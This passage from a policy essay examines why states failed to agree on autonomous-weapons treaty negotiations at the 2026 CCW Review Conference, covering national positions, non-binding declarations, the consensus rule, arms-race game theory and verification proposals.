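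The Trump administration also objects to international control of AI in general. In November 2025 it voted against a resolution on military AI that did little more than arrange a meeting to exchange views. The American delegation said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The United States did not attend the meeting when it took place in Geneva in June 2026, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

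The United States also voted against a 2025 resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, as did Britain and France. All three governments had said in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, so the vote is weak evidence that the United States wants to hand those decisions to machines.

Existing law does cover autonomous weapons, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon. But it sets no limit on how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover, and it has no rule on whether software may select people as targets. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that most governments at the November conference thought the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting.

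CCW members filled a similar gap in 1995, when they adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, even though general law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. All four governments later joined the protocol, so they have accepted that a specific rule can be useful even where a general one applies. The United States could reply that blinding lasers were a narrow category that hardly any army depended on, whereas software can add autonomy to almost any weapon.

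### Ukraine, a country at war

Ukraine's president has called for international rules more urgently than the other three governments have. "We need global rules now for how AI can be used in weapons," Volodymyr Zelensky told the General Assembly in September 2025, comparing the task to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected that drones would soon attack people by themselves.

A treaty could nevertheless hurt Ukraine if Ukraine kept the rules and Russia did not. Ukraine has already faced this problem with landmines. It joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, while Russia stayed out and used such mines after its invasion. In June 2025 Zelensky signed a decree to take Ukraine out of the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which had abstained with Ukraine in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, also decided to leave the landmine treaty in 2025.

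A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would currently require few changes at the front, because Ukrainian pilots normally choose the targets themselves. If jamming began to cut most drones' links to their pilots before the pilots could find a target, Ukraine would have to choose between ineffective drones and drones that search for soldiers on their own.

### Declarations without legal force

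Governments have also signed several non-binding declarations on military AI. Most came from a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). The declarations are based on the premise that armed forces will use AI, and they call for careful use, for example by keeping clear chains of command.

The first summit, in the Netherlands in February 2023, ended with a call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. The United States also launched its own political declaration there, with ten measures for responsible use. By March 2024, 54 countries had endorsed the declaration, including Ukraine but not China. About 60 countries, including the United States, backed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined to.

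Support had fallen by the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's declaration, which set out 20 principles and affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Reuters did not name India among the major signatories.

The American refusal is hard to reconcile with the United States' stated preference in Geneva for voluntary guidelines over a treaty, because the principles it declined to join seven months before the September session were also voluntary. It may have objected to particular wording, or it may want guidelines only if it can shape them. India prefers a political instrument to a treaty but joined neither of the 2023 declarations, possibly because both came from outside the CCW, where it wants to keep all work on the issue.

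### The September session

The expert group met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September, less than a week after the appeal. Most countries supported the draft text, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to Le Poidevin's diplomatic sources. The United States formally asked at least six other countries for support. One diplomat took this as a good sign, reasoning that a government that wanted the talks to fail would have little reason to lobby.

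The group adopted a text. AFP, in a report carried by Geo News, presented it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, but Løvold, who edits a newsletter on the laws of war, called it heavily watered-down.

Two proposals for the next stage followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, proposed 30 days of negotiations, split evenly between 2027 and 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028.

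### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda on the opening day, 16 November. Diplomats had expected it to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026).

By midweek, a large majority of states wanted more than the conference eventually agreed to. A campaign headline read *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist described the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Jurist's wording is weaker, since a government open to negotiating has not promised to accept the result. About a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

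Schialer's proposal then lost its main parts one by one. The table follows Løvold's account of the closed-door talks.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" is an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
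| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The change of verb matters because "negotiate" normally means governments are working towards a text they intend to adopt, while "elaborate" commits them only to drafting. The session ended shortly before 5:00 on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report.

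Russia was the final holdout. It reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The United States also opposed a treaty mandate and argued for voluntary norms. Jurist and Løvold hold both countries responsible, and the concessions on the last night were meant to satisfy both. But since Russia was prepared to block the decision alone, it is impossible to know whether the United States would have blocked it without Russia.

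Neither Jurist nor Løvold describes a comparable objection from China, India or Ukraine, but this doesn't show that the three supported a treaty. India had in September backed the American preference for guidelines, so it probably had little reason to resist the weaker wording. China could still propose its narrow definition when drafting begins.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss government called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate. The timing helps explain the Swiss view, because the old mandate ended in 2026 and the group might have had no mandate to continue without an agreement.

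### What the consensus rule does

The CCW takes a decision only if no member formally objects, so one country can block a text that the other 127 support. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent.

This gives an advantage to whoever wants an agreement least. A government that is content with the current law loses nothing if a conference fails, so it can wait while the others offer concessions. On the last night in Geneva, the deadline effectively weakened the bargaining position of the treaty's supporters.

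The rule also lets any member stop the others from making rules for themselves within the CCW. A new protocol, like the CCW's others, would bind only the countries that joined it, so Russia could have let the majority negotiate one and then stayed out. Instead, it objected and blocked the protocol.

Supporters of consensus can reasonably reply that rules on weapons achieve little if the countries with the weapons reject them, which is close to India's main argument. But consensus has produced few rules lately. The CCW's newest protocol, on clearing unexploded weapons after a war, dates from 2003.

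### The arms-race argument

Governments often defend autonomous weapons by saying that their rivals will build them anyway. Trump's June memorandum made this argument. If only one side limits itself, it may lose a war to the other.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented example below, higher numbers are better for the first country.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival cheats |
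|---|---|---|
| **First country keeps the limit** | 3 | 1 |
| **First country cheats** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the first country gains a point by cheating. The rival faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 2 points each, instead of the 3 each they would have had by keeping the limit.

A limit can still hold if each side is more likely than not to catch the other cheating in time. Suppose the rival keeps the limit unless it discovers cheating, which it does with probability *p*. It then builds the weapons too, leaving the cheat with 2 instead of 4. Cheating is therefore worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, on average, which is less than 3 if *p* is more than one half.

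The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much a cheat would gain. If successful cheating were worth only 3.2 instead of 4, its average value would be 3.2 − 1.2*p*, and a one-in-six chance of detection would be enough. The argument is therefore strong against banning a weapon that could decide a war, but weak against banning one that gives little advantage. An unpredictable drone that may attack its owner's troops probably gives little advantage. A drone that can find soldiers under heavy jamming might decide a war.

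The example is too simple in some ways. Many countries are involved, and none of them knows how useful the weapons will be. Governments also differ on whether they would prefer mutual restraint. A country that believes it is ahead might choose an open race, and the Trump administration has described AI as a race that America should win. Verification would not persuade a government that prefers a race to accept a treaty.

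### Why software is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missile silos on satellite images, and a silo takes months to build. But autonomous and semi-autonomous drones can look identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine their software, which armies have good reason to keep secret because an enemy could use it to design better camouflage and decoys.

Even a full inspection would soon be out of date. An army could show inspectors software that waits for a pilot to mark a target, then update thousands of drones the following week with software that doesn't wait. If the drones already had both modes, the army would only need to change its operators' orders.

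Treaty supporters have suggested checking how armies use the weapons instead. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including the video and the operator's command. The army would compute a short code from the record, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one frame. It would give only the hash to an international body. If somebody later accused the army of an autonomous attack, it could release the record, and the body could check that the record matched the hash.

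This would protect military secrets in the meantime and make it hard to forge a record after an accusation. It would not prove that the original record was genuine or that the army had recorded every attack. It works best for drones that keep their radio link, because the video and commands from a jammed drone's final approach may never reach anyone.

Investigators can also find evidence in wreckage. After the strike in Zaporizhzhia, they recovered code that listed the types of object the drone would attack. If a treaty prohibited target profiles that represent people, finding soldiers on such a list would be strong evidence of a violation. Investigators could not catch every case, but by the reasoning above, a moderate chance of discovery may be enough to deter violations where the military advantage is small.

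Supporters can also point out that many laws of war work without inspectors. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies have mostly kept to it. That may be because they had little use for the lasers, so the precedent is less encouraging for weapons that armies badly want.

### A treaty without the major powers

States can also make a treaty outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots has urged governments to negotiate "with all those who are willing", and after the November conference Løvold concluded that countries serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. A group of states could organise its own conference, as supporters of the landmine ban did, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote.

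Either method would get around a Russian or American veto, but both countries could still decline to join. The United States, China, India and Russia have never joined the mine ban. The General Assembly opened negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. By October 2025, 95 states had signed it, none of them nuclear-armed. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have a similar membership.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could still affect countries that did not join. Manufacturers in member states might stop selling parts for banned weapons, and a government that used them would face more criticism from its allies. Supporters could also finish a text in a year or two without weakening it to satisfy Russia. But the 163 countries that voted in favor in October would not necessarily join, because they were voting for talks in the CCW, where the main military powers would have taken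 part.

Ukraine is the most likely of the four governments to consider a binding treaty, because it signed the declaration in Spain and has publicly asked for rules. But if it joined one during the war, it would accept limits that Russia refuses even to negotiate.
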